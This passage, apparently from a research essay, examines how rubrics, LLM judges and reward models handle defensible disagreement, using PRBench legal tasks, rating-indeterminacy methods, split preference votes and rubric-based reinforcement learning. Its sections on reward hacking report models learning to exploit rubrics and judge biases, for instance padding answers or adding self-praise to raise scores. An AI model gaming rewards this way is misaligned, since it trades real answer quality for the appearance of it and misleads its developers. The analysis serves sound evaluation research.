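Akyürek and colleagues require every criterion to be "objective", meaning that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. But a criterion can be easy to apply and still be contestable. For example, anyone can tell whether an answer recommends subletting, even when it is debatable whether subletting is the right advice.

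In the validation study, experts who hadn't written the tasks approved 93.9% of the criteria as well constructed, accurate and relevant. This figure has the same limit, because the experts weren't asked whether an answer that failed a criterion could also be defensible. A lawyer could approve a criterion as a sensible thing to reward while preferring a different strategy herself.

Agreement was lower when experts had to apply the criteria. According to Scale AI, two experts agreed on whether an answer met a criterion 79.6% of the time across 101 tasks, with a kappa of 0.59. The benchmark's LLM judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

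Recent scores are another reason to ask what the legal rubrics reward. On Scale AI's leaderboard in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1 out of 100 on the legal tasks, while the much older GPT-5 scores 49.0. The newer model probably doesn't know less law. It may give more selective advice and lose points for what it leaves out, or it may recommend strategies that the rubric writers didn't favour. The overall score can't distinguish between these explanations, but the category scores could help.

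### A fact, a prediction and a preference in one rubric

One of PRBench's legal tasks comes from a defence lawyer in New Hampshire. Police searched a client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed them on his phone. An officer arrested him in his driveway while he was still filming, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. These are three of the criteria, slightly shortened.

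| Criterion | Points | PRBench's category | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) as the prevailing law in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region | +10 | Legal accuracy | Checkable fact |
| States that the wiretapping charge will probably be dismissed | +8 | Application of law to facts | Prediction |
| States that the lawyer may wish to put the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss | +3 | Practical utility | Preference about tactics |

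A grader can look up *Glik* and confirm what the court decided. Even this criterion is a little narrow, since an answer that correctly explained the right to film police but cited a later case applying the same rule would lose all ten points. It would be safer to give most of the points for stating the rule and a few for citing good authority.

The prosecutor criterion is different because competent lawyers could choose either to talk to the prosecutor early or not to. An early conversation might persuade the prosecutor to drop the charge and spare the client months of worry, but it would also reveal the defence's best argument and give the prosecutor time to prepare a reply. The choice may depend on what the lawyer knows about the prosecutor. An answer loses only three points for choosing the course the rubric doesn't favour, but the same rubric appears to treat mentioning a motion to suppress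 evidence as a serious fault. Many defence lawyers would at least raise that option after a search without a warrant.

### Writing criteria for defensible answers

A rubric writer who spots a preference like this can keep the criterion but have it **accept any of several positions**. It could read "recommends a workable first step, such as approaching the prosecutor or filing the motion without warning." Similarly, one criterion in PRBench's finance rubrics gives 7 points to an answer that names at least two of six ways to time payments during a cash shortage. Requiring two makes sense for tactics that a bank can combine. With rival strategies, the criterion should require only one, or it will reward answers that list every strategy without committing to any. The writer also has to think of the alternatives, as with NOHARM's equivalent treatments. Ending the list with "or another step that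 a competent defence lawyer could justify" helps, but it gives the grader more discretion.

Another option is to **require the reasons** instead of the conclusion: "explains what the client could gain or lose if the prosecutor sees the argument before the motion." An answer can then earn the points whichever course it recommends. The grader can also check whether the reasons are true. If an answer says that the prosecutor has a legal duty to drop the charge after hearing about *Glik*, a separate negative criterion can penalise that false claim without penalising the recommendation. These criteria are harder to apply consistently, because the grader has to decide how much explanation is enough. Naming one or two considerations that any adequate answer would mention makes this easier.

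Sometimes an answer should disclose that a point is disputed. The New Hampshire rubric gives 8 points for arguing that the officer couldn't expect privacy even while searching inside the house. But elsewhere it describes the constitutional right as a right to film police in public places, so the argument about the house is less certain than the one about the driveway. A better criterion would reward an answer for making the argument and warning that a court might not accept it. Similarly, the 8 points for predicting dismissal could go to an answer that assesses the motion's chances and says what might defeat it. A confident prediction could still earn those points if it named the main risk.

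Disclosure is the easiest of the three to overuse. If a rubric demands it everywhere, a model can gain points by adding "lawyers differ on this" to settled law, which would be a factual mistake. Before requiring disclosure, the rubric's writer should have evidence of a real dispute, such as conflicting decisions or two experienced lawyers who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. The dispute should also matter to the client, unlike a minor preference about which day to file a motion.

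A developer can also combine the two methods. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform comparisons rather than to produce a score. Hershcovich and colleagues propose recording errors first when grading literary interpretation, and graders could do the same in the New Hampshire case, using criteria on the right to film police and the elements of the wiretapping offence. A defence lawyer who has seen those errors would then compare the two strategies and say which she would rather follow and why.

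## Letting raters mark more than one verdict as reasonable

A defence lawyer comparing two strategies might think that either would serve the client. If the rating form accepts only one answer, she has to choose, and her choice looks the same as a firm opinion. When a developer tests an LLM judge against human verdicts, the judge can then lose marks for giving the other answer, which she would also have accepted.

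*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could consider more than one rating reasonable. A forced choice makes the rater pick one anyway, whereas a response set contains every rating they find reasonable.

### The same votes from different opinions

Ten raters have to mark a forecast from the tenant's case, that she would probably find a subtenant within a month, as "misleading" or "not misleading". Here are two invented groups of ten, sorted by the verdicts each rater would accept.

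| Verdicts the rater finds reasonable | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "misleading" | 4 | 4 |
| Only "not misleading" | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 6 |
| Vote if each must pick one | 6 to 4 for "not misleading" | 6 to 4 for "not misleading" |

The six raters in group B consider the case borderline and give the system the benefit of the doubt. An LLM judge that answers "not misleading" matches the majority in both groups. That verdict has the most support in group A, but in group B four raters think it is wrong, and no one there would have objected to "misleading".

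For a question with two verdicts, the link between response sets and votes is:

Share choosing "misleading" = share accepting only "misleading" + p × share accepting both

Here p is the probability that a rater who accepts both verdicts picks "misleading" when forced to choose. Nobody in group A accepts both, so the share voting "misleading" is 0.4. In group B, p is 0, so the share is 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4. If all the raters accepted both and p were 0.4, the expected vote would be the same. Recruiting a thousand raters for each group wouldn't help distinguish the groups, because both votes would still split 60 to 40.

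The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), has a fuller model that also allows for slips. A rater's "stable" response set is the one they would consistently give when working carefully, and what they mark on the day may differ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has a separate option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a third option, "both are reasonable", and telling raters to use it whenever it applies. (RAND's middle rating comes close, but its raters could also use it for patients they couldn't judge.)

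Clearer instructions can remove some of the indeterminacy, but people can easily overestimate how much. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that finds and clarifies the rubric clauses on which LLM judges disagree. Afterward, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with human raters.

### Collecting, combining and comparing ratings

Guerdan and colleagues break the validation of a judge into three decisions: how to collect ratings, how to combine them, and how to compare the humans' ratings with the judge's.

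The wording of the question affects which verdicts raters mark. In one toxicity study, one prompt asked for the option that "best applies" and the other for all options that "could reasonably apply". The second sets a lower bar, because a rater may be fairly sure that a comment is toxic and still accept that a sensible person could call it harmless. A rater who marks two verdicts may therefore still prefer one of them. A developer who wants to know both which verdict raters prefer and which ones they consider reasonable has to ask both questions.

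There are four main ways to combine the ratings. The last two need response sets, and only they tell the groups apart.

| What the developer keeps | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The most common choice | "Not misleading" | "Not misleading" |
| Share choosing "misleading" and "not misleading" | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Verdicts that at least half find reasonable | "Not misleading" | Both |
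| Share finding each verdict reasonable | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 0.6 |

The usual comparison is the hit rate, the share of items on which the judge gives the most common human choice, though kappa is also popular. Many papers report several statistics, but the extra ones can add less than they seem to. According to *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a survey of 24 papers, five common correlation measures give the same number when a criterion is simply met or unmet.

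Guerdan and colleagues prefer to compare the shares in the last row. For each verdict, they square the difference between the humans' share and the judge's, then add up the results. A lower total means the judge is closer to the humans. Suppose one judge always finds only "not misleading" reasonable, which gives shares of 0 for "misleading" and 1 for "not misleading". A second judge always finds both verdicts reasonable, which gives shares of 1 and 1, but picks "misleading" when forced to choose one.

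| Judge | Matches the majority vote | Squared error, group A | Squared error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | In both groups | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Second | In neither group | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The first judge has the higher hit rate in both groups. It also has the lower squared error in group A, but in group B the second judge's squared error is much lower. Under forced choice, the second judge differs from the human raters in group B only on borderline cases, which it decides against the system and they decide in the system's favour.

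To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers also test how well a judge does two jobs a developer might need it for. One is filtering, where the developer withholds an answer if more than a certain share of raters would mark "misleading" as a reasonable verdict. The other is estimating how often a model's answers are misleading.

The developer has to choose the cut-off, because statistics can't determine what it should be. With a cut-off of one half, the forecast would pass in group A and fail in group B, although six of group B's raters would also accept "not misleading". That cut-off might be too strict for a forecast about subtenants. For a drug dose, a developer might reasonably withhold an answer even when only a fifth of the raters would accept "misleading".

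### Nine judges on eleven tasks

The final version of the paper tests nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. The standard approach, which relies on forced choices, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Guerdan and colleagues write in the guide to their code that changes in the ranking were common across tasks and sometimes severe. In their example, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth with forced choices.

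The earlier toxicity study shows how such a reversal happens. It used 200 online comments that people had already rated by forced choice, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" combined into one option. Guerdan and colleagues didn't know how many of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. When they assumed none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges and made the same filtering decision as the human raters on 61% of comments. When they assumed 30% would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters on 55% of comments and Mistral Small matched them on 84%. Ranking the judges by hit rate put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in both cases.

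These numbers depend heavily on the assumption. The team had picked comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, and the decision on such comments can easily change if a few raters would also have accepted the other verdict. The team argued that 30% was plausible because the two judges closest to the human raters had values at least that high. This is weak support, because which judges are closest depends on the value assumed for the raters. The code for the final version also has a setting for reconstructing response sets from forced choices, so the 31% probably rests partly on a similar assumption.

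A developer can replace the assumption with data. According to the guide, about 100 ratings with both a forced choice and a response set are enough to reconstruct the response sets for the rest with "reasonable fidelity". If half of the people in this sample who chose "not misleading" also accepted "misleading", the developer could assume that the same proportion of everyone else who chose "not misleading" would too.

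This takes little effort, and it may well be enough to rank judges. It doesn't help with individual answers if the developer applies one average rate to all of them. The developer would estimate that seven out of ten raters accept "misleading" in both groups, when the true numbers are four in group A and ten in group B.

When fewer than 100 such ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full spread of human votes with the spread of the judge's answers over repeated runs, rather than comparing only the most common answer from each. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. A form with an option for every possible set of reasonable verdicts did as well with one rating per item as an ordinary form did with three.

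### Looking at split items separately

Most existing test sets contain only forced choices, often from a few raters per item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports results separately for items on which raters were unanimous and items on which they split, because disagreement among raters can carry information. The study covers 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks, including HealthBench, and each item consists of one text and one criterion.

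The researchers compared three inexpensive LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two models that return only a probability for each permitted answer, one of which is TypeSafe's Jev. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each of seven sets that use rating levels, 84 in all. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

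When four AI judges agree with each other and contradict the human label, they may share a blind spot, or the label may represent one side of a dispute. Six of the seven sets had several raters per item, and 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on those sets were on items where the raters disagreed. The label for such an item is a rounded average, so some of the raters may have given the same verdict as the judges. The other ten errors contradict every rater, which makes them much better evidence against the judges. They still aren't conclusive, because the raters may have followed a convention that the judges' instructions left out.

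The 62 errors don't show that disagreement among raters caused the judges' mistakes, because split items are common in these sets. An item counts as split even if the raters were only one level apart. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by language learners, 47% of the labels came from averages exactly halfway between two levels, which can only happen if raters differ. How harsh a judge looks can therefore depend on rounding. Perplexity's Decider, the other probability model, scored essays 0.46 levels too low on average when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded halves up, but the gap disappeared when they rounded halves down.

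Disagreement among raters does not account for all of the LLM judges' errors. A single ELLIPSE rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched the label between 14% and 30% of the time.

Guerdan and colleagues' model implies another limit to separating the items. Ten raters might all accept both verdicts but give the system the benefit of the doubt when they can choose only one. Their vote is then unanimous, so the item looks settled and a judge's verdict of "misleading" appears to contradict all of them. A developer who collects only a few response sets should therefore include some unanimous items.

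### Raters who tick everything

In their guide, Guerdan and colleagues consider what happens if raters always select several options, and argue that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. That is a good answer if the raters find every option they select reasonable, but not if they are tired and tick every box to save effort.

The authors suggest that response sets may be less work than forced choices for yes-or-no questions, since raters no longer have to agonise over borderline cases. Response sets may be more work when there are many options. The authors say this needs more research.

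They also argue that careless ratings do little harm when the aim is to rank judges, because every judge is compared with the same ratings. Their simulations support this even when 30% of ratings contain careless errors. However, they created the simulated judges by adding random variation to the human ratings, so no judge benefited more than another from the raters' errors. Real judges might benefit unequally. Suppose half of the raters on each side in group A tick both boxes out of laziness. The shares accepting "misleading" and "not misleading" rise from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8. The first judge's squared error rises from 0.32 to 0.53, and the second's falls from 0.52 to 0.13. The second judge now ranks above the first because it accepts both verdicts, as the careless raters did.

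The paper's first version concedes that rankings can reverse under conditions like these, and finds that slips can badly distort estimates of how common a problem is, especially when they favour one verdict. In the example, the forecast would go from passing the filter to failing it, although no rater had changed their mind. The authors recommend attention checks. For response sets, a good check would be an item with only one defensible verdict, such as whether 30 days' notice is enough under a lease that requires 60. A rater who ticks both answers probably isn't reading the questions.

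### Lenient raters and real mistakes

A rater can also tick both boxes in good faith and be wrong. If six of ten raters skim the lease and decide that "correct" is a reasonable verdict on the 30-day notice period, the mistake looks like a matter of opinion. Guerdan and colleagues don't directly answer this objection. Their model treats a tick as an error only if the rater wouldn't give it consistently when working carefully. A careful rater with a false belief, like the one who was wrong about vitamin D, would make the same mistake consistently, so the model wouldn't treat it as an error.

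Raters can disagree because one is more lenient, even when only one verdict is reasonable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of LLM judges to score answers during training and set aside those on which the two disagreed. In four runs, this removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the removed answers. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state clearly that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued that overriding it could be justified, and GPT-4o mini still rated it highly. People can reasonably disagree about the ethics, but not about whether the answer contained the required statement.

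A developer can reduce the risk by asking about the fact and the judgment separately, as Hershcovich and colleagues propose. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), LLM judges assessed whether models had distorted real events when retelling them, and whether each distortion was legitimate. Three of the researchers then relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed. The three researchers all agreed in about four in ten of the cases where the question was whether a distortion had occurred, and in one in ten of those where the question was whether it was legitimate. One researcher attributed almost all of the 18 legitimacy cases to the narrator's freedom, while another thought most of them distorted who was accountable.

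These cases were few and deliberately hard. The authors still disagreed on most of the factual ones, so separating the questions won't settle every factual dispute, but it lets a developer use a different form for each kind of question. Raters checking the notice period would have the lease in front of them and give one verdict, with "can't tell" as the only alternative. Raters judging the subtenant forecast could mark both verdicts as reasonable but would have to say why. One might write that she knows nothing about demand for flats in the building, which the developer could look up. If another writes that "misleading" could mean false or merely unsupported, the criterion needs to be clearer.

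## What reward models learn from split votes

Developers also use raters' votes to train reward models. The standard method represents disagreement among raters poorly.

### How votes become rewards

Most reward models trained on pairwise votes use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a number, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

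P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

The modelled probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 in A's favour gives 0.95. A 60 to 40 vote for A implies a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose answer A tells the tenant to pay the fee and answer B tells her to sublet. The gap between their reward scores would be 0.41 whether every rater would choose A six times in ten, or 60% of raters would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the training target as the average of the raters' individual probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.6 in both cases. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), recovering the mix of opinions requires rankings of three or more answers, not just more pairwise votes.

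Many developers discard even the 0.41 by keeping only the majority's choice, so votes of 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 both become "A is better". If a reward model is trained on the 3 to 2 vote itself, its loss is lowest when the gap is 0.41, but if it is trained on the majority label, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Training can also exaggerate an accurate reward gap. Developers usually train a model to earn higher rewards while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, this multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.41 from the raters' 60 to 40 split would then make the model give A, which tells the tenant to pay the fee, about 98% of the time.

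### Ten reasons for a split vote

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) examines why raters disagree, and is the source of the figures on disagreement and error that Xu and colleagues cite. It uses the individual votes behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters comparing each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

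| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
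| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts and other faults | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a split vote can have several causes. The most common cause is length, so a split vote on the tenant's two answers may show only that some raters prefer short answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from personal preferences rather than raters' mistakes. That is plausible for length and format, but the table is weak evidence about raters' mistakes. Its "errors" are faults in the answers, which some raters missed or minded less than others. None of the ten causes covers a rater who misread an answer or clicked carelessly.

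### Confident scores for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on both datasets and tested each on 500 new pairs. One model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, rated the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

Training on every vote instead of the majority label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident about everything, including pairs where raters agreed. It didn't help them distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Given one of each from MultiPref, the model trained on every vote would pick out the divided pair 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

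The proposed alternative gives each answer a mean reward and a variance. The model uses these to predict what share of raters will call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one, and it learns by matching the real shares. It predicts the preferred answer about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model. It picks out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is too weak to decide whether any particular dispute is real but could help a developer choose which prompts to check by hand.

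LLM judges were just as decisive as the standard reward models. One picked a winner on 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On ambiguous prompts, judges gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification. A model trained on those scores would learn not to ask the tenant about her savings before recommending anything, though a good adviser might well do so.

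### Prompts with more than one correct answer

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separates prompts with one correct answer from prompts with several. For 150 pairs of answers from six datasets, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompts had one correct answer, and at 0.57 on the other 106. The difference is partly because a larger share of the 106 came from datasets that weren't used in the reward model's training. On datasets used in its training, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69.

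To improve the predictions, the researchers had Llama 3 70B judge every training pair ten times and turned its votes into a margin:

Margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A vote of 10 to 0 gives a margin of 1, and a vote of 6 to 4 gives 0.2. During training, the reward model has to score the preferred answer further above the other one when the margin is larger. Training with these margins raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63 and left the other figure almost unchanged.

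The method is cheap and works with old datasets that have only one human vote per pair. But ten samples from one language model don't represent the views of ten people. If Llama consistently favours one school of opinion, it will vote 10 to 0 on a question that divides experts, and the margin will then widen the reward gap when it should have narrowed it.

### Vote shares help, but only so far

Later work supports keeping the vote shares. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's vote shares and another on its majority labels. The majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (75.9% against 71.7%). But on a second test, its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50%", while the vote-share model's error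 was 0.236. When the team used the reward models to train a small language model, the majority-label model also led to a quick decline in the language model's quality, as measured by a stronger reward model.

They also found a problem with predicting a variance for each answer. If you double every mean and every standard deviation, all the predicted votes stay the same, so the votes alone can't show how large the deviations are. (The fixed cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for slight and strong preferences probably help here.)

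Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking whether each answer, judged on its own, clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of raters would put an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions of the answer vary more. Accuracy on RewardBench rose to between 78% and 82%. But in these experiments another reward model or an LLM judge decided which answers cleared the bars, so the deviations don't directly measure human disagreement.

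Some preference data may conflict too much for one reward model to learn from. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), combining pairs that reflected opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. This is plausible because if advice to sublet wins one comparison and loses the next, formatting may be the best remaining predictor of which answer wins.

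The majority label can be arbitrary. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who rated each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. When two votes split, the "majority" label depends on a tie-breaking rule.

### How a rubric turns an opinion into a target

Developers can also skip the votes and use a rubric's score as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on one reference answer. Their standard weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. The reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned.

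The paper's best rubric-based method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall mark out of ten. It also did up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test, which is useful evidence because that test isn't graded with a rubric. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from the reference answer, but the opinions in the rubric seem to come from there too.

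If the reference answer for the tenant recommends paying the fee, the rubric might give 1.0 points for the 60-day notice period, 0.7 for recommending the fee and 0.3 for explaining the risk of unpaid rent. Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, which has the model write 16 answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 get the notice period right and explain the risk, but half recommend the fee and half recommend subletting, the first half score 1 and the second half score 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. All the answers get the same points for the facts, so the model learns only to recommend paying the fee.

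Giving the opinion a smaller weight wouldn't prevent this. GRPO normally divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which turns these scores into +1 and −1 whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.1. The weight matters only when the answers also differ in other ways, which happens less often as the model learns the facts.

It is safer to reward any defensible recommendation, or to let the judge skip a criterion. *RAR^2* (2026) adds a "drop" verdict for criteria that shouldn't count towards a particular answer's reward. Experts chose it for 13% to 15% of the items they checked. In the tenant's case, a judge could drop a criterion about how to pay the fee if the answer recommends subletting.

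### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Scores on the training rubric are bound to rise during training, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models compare a model's answers to medical questions before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less factually correct.

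About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including something, so an answer could earn points for each required fact and lose little or nothing for adding false claims. Such criteria may be easier to exploit, but there is a reason to use them. In *Autorubric* (2026), criteria that check for a mention led to less disagreement (21.5%) than criteria that require critical analysis (27.9%).

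When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned points that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

How the points are added up also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could miss the most important decision and make up the points with minor advice. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

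To fix this, the researchers grouped related criteria and awarded points only if an answer met the whole group and didn't trigger a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the consensus criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Grouping suits facts and safety steps, but it would make a contestable criterion more harmful. If "recommends paying the fee" were in the same group as the notice period, an answer that recommended subletting would lose the points for both.

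A judge's own preferences can shape training too, even if they aren't in the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, generally sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. On HealthBench, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

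These preferences were cruder and probably stronger than a judge's preference for one legal strategy. But good answers often contain a strategy, so a model might learn that kind of preference early.

### Nine experts and no single target

Training on one expert's judgments would give a consistent target only if that expert judged consistently. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could reproduce the scores that nine experts gave business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Without any examples from an expert, Llama 3.1 8B matched one expert's scores exactly 33.78% of the time and another's only 2.33%. After training on a few of each expert's scores, its exact matches ranged from 21.51% to 45.92% across experts.

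A low rate of exact matches can exaggerate how much the experts' standards differ, because a harsh expert and a lenient one could rank every proposal in the same order and never give the same score. Guessing at random among ten scores would match 10% of the time, so a rate of 2.33% suggests that the model and the expert were using different parts of the scale.

The experts also described their criteria. With one training method, adding these descriptions improved the model's match with one expert, made no difference for another and worsened it for the other seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that they wrote down reasons they hadn't used. The model did better on technical validity (36% exact matches) than on innovativeness (4%), which depends more on outside knowledge and values.

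About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. (All the reported shares are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight scores.)

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model should represent a range of expert views instead of imitating one expert. The differences between experts support this, but changes in a single expert's scores over time are more ambiguous. An expert who gives a proposal a 3 in spring and a 4 in summer may have changed her mind for a good reason, or may be inconsistent. A model that learned both scores as legitimate views would learn some noise.

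### When a split vote hides an error

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many votes don't express a stable opinion. One rater saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0, though the requests differed only in wording.

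When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters considered the prompts more harmful. Part of that difference may be mechanical, because someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove a more permissive point of view. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

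Consistency checks also can't catch a stable false belief, and keeping every vote would preserve it. Suppose three of five raters prefer an answer that gives the tenant 30 days' notice, and the other two reject it because they read the lease. Training on the majority vote would teach the model the mistake. Training on the vote shares would still score the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and a model that also predicts variance might mark it as merely controversial.

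Multiplying how often votes split by the share of splits that involve errors puts such splits at between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. At that rate, a developer who treated every split in a set of 10,000 pairs as legitimate would preserve more than 500 disputes that involve an error in an answer.

It would be better to settle the facts before anyone votes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its training pairs from properties such as correctness and faithfulness. When three more LLM judges assessed the same 2,400 answers, the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and switched in only 1.2%. The judges could make the same mistakes, so someone should still check a sample against the sources.

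In the tenant's case, a developer could make two sets of answer pairs. In the first, an answer with the correct notice period always beats one with the wrong period, whatever the raters preferred. In the second, both answers have the correct period, and raters vote on whether the tenant should pay the fee or sublet. The developer should record a 3 to 2 vote in this second set as a 3 to 2 split.

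## Philosophical questions: grading the argument instead of the conclusion

A grader can check how much notice a tenant has to give by reading the lease, but no comparable source settles whether insects can suffer or whether it is morally acceptable for a couple to use IVF to choose a deaf child. Graders who mark answers to such questions by their conclusions will mostly reward answers they agree with.

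In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose grading arguments instead of conclusions. They call a question "conceptual" if people have neither the right answer nor an accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by arguing. They claim that experts disagree less about how good an argument is than about whether its conclusion is true, especially when they can see what the argument responds to.

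Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply that people's intuitions about an act seem to depend on more than its consequences, or that the theory runs into problems when the amount of good is infinite. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first reply is more central but relies on intuition, and that the second is harder to dispute. If Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases, they can also agree that the second reply is nearly irrelevant.

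Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet textbooks teach arguments that both sides consider important. This suggests that graders who disagree about a conclusion might still agree about the arguments, but it is easier to agree that an argument is important than to agree on how much it weakens the position it targets.

### Seven ratings for each critique

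The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contained 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques of them by August 2026, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The positions come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and language models, among other sources, and cover topics such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

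| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
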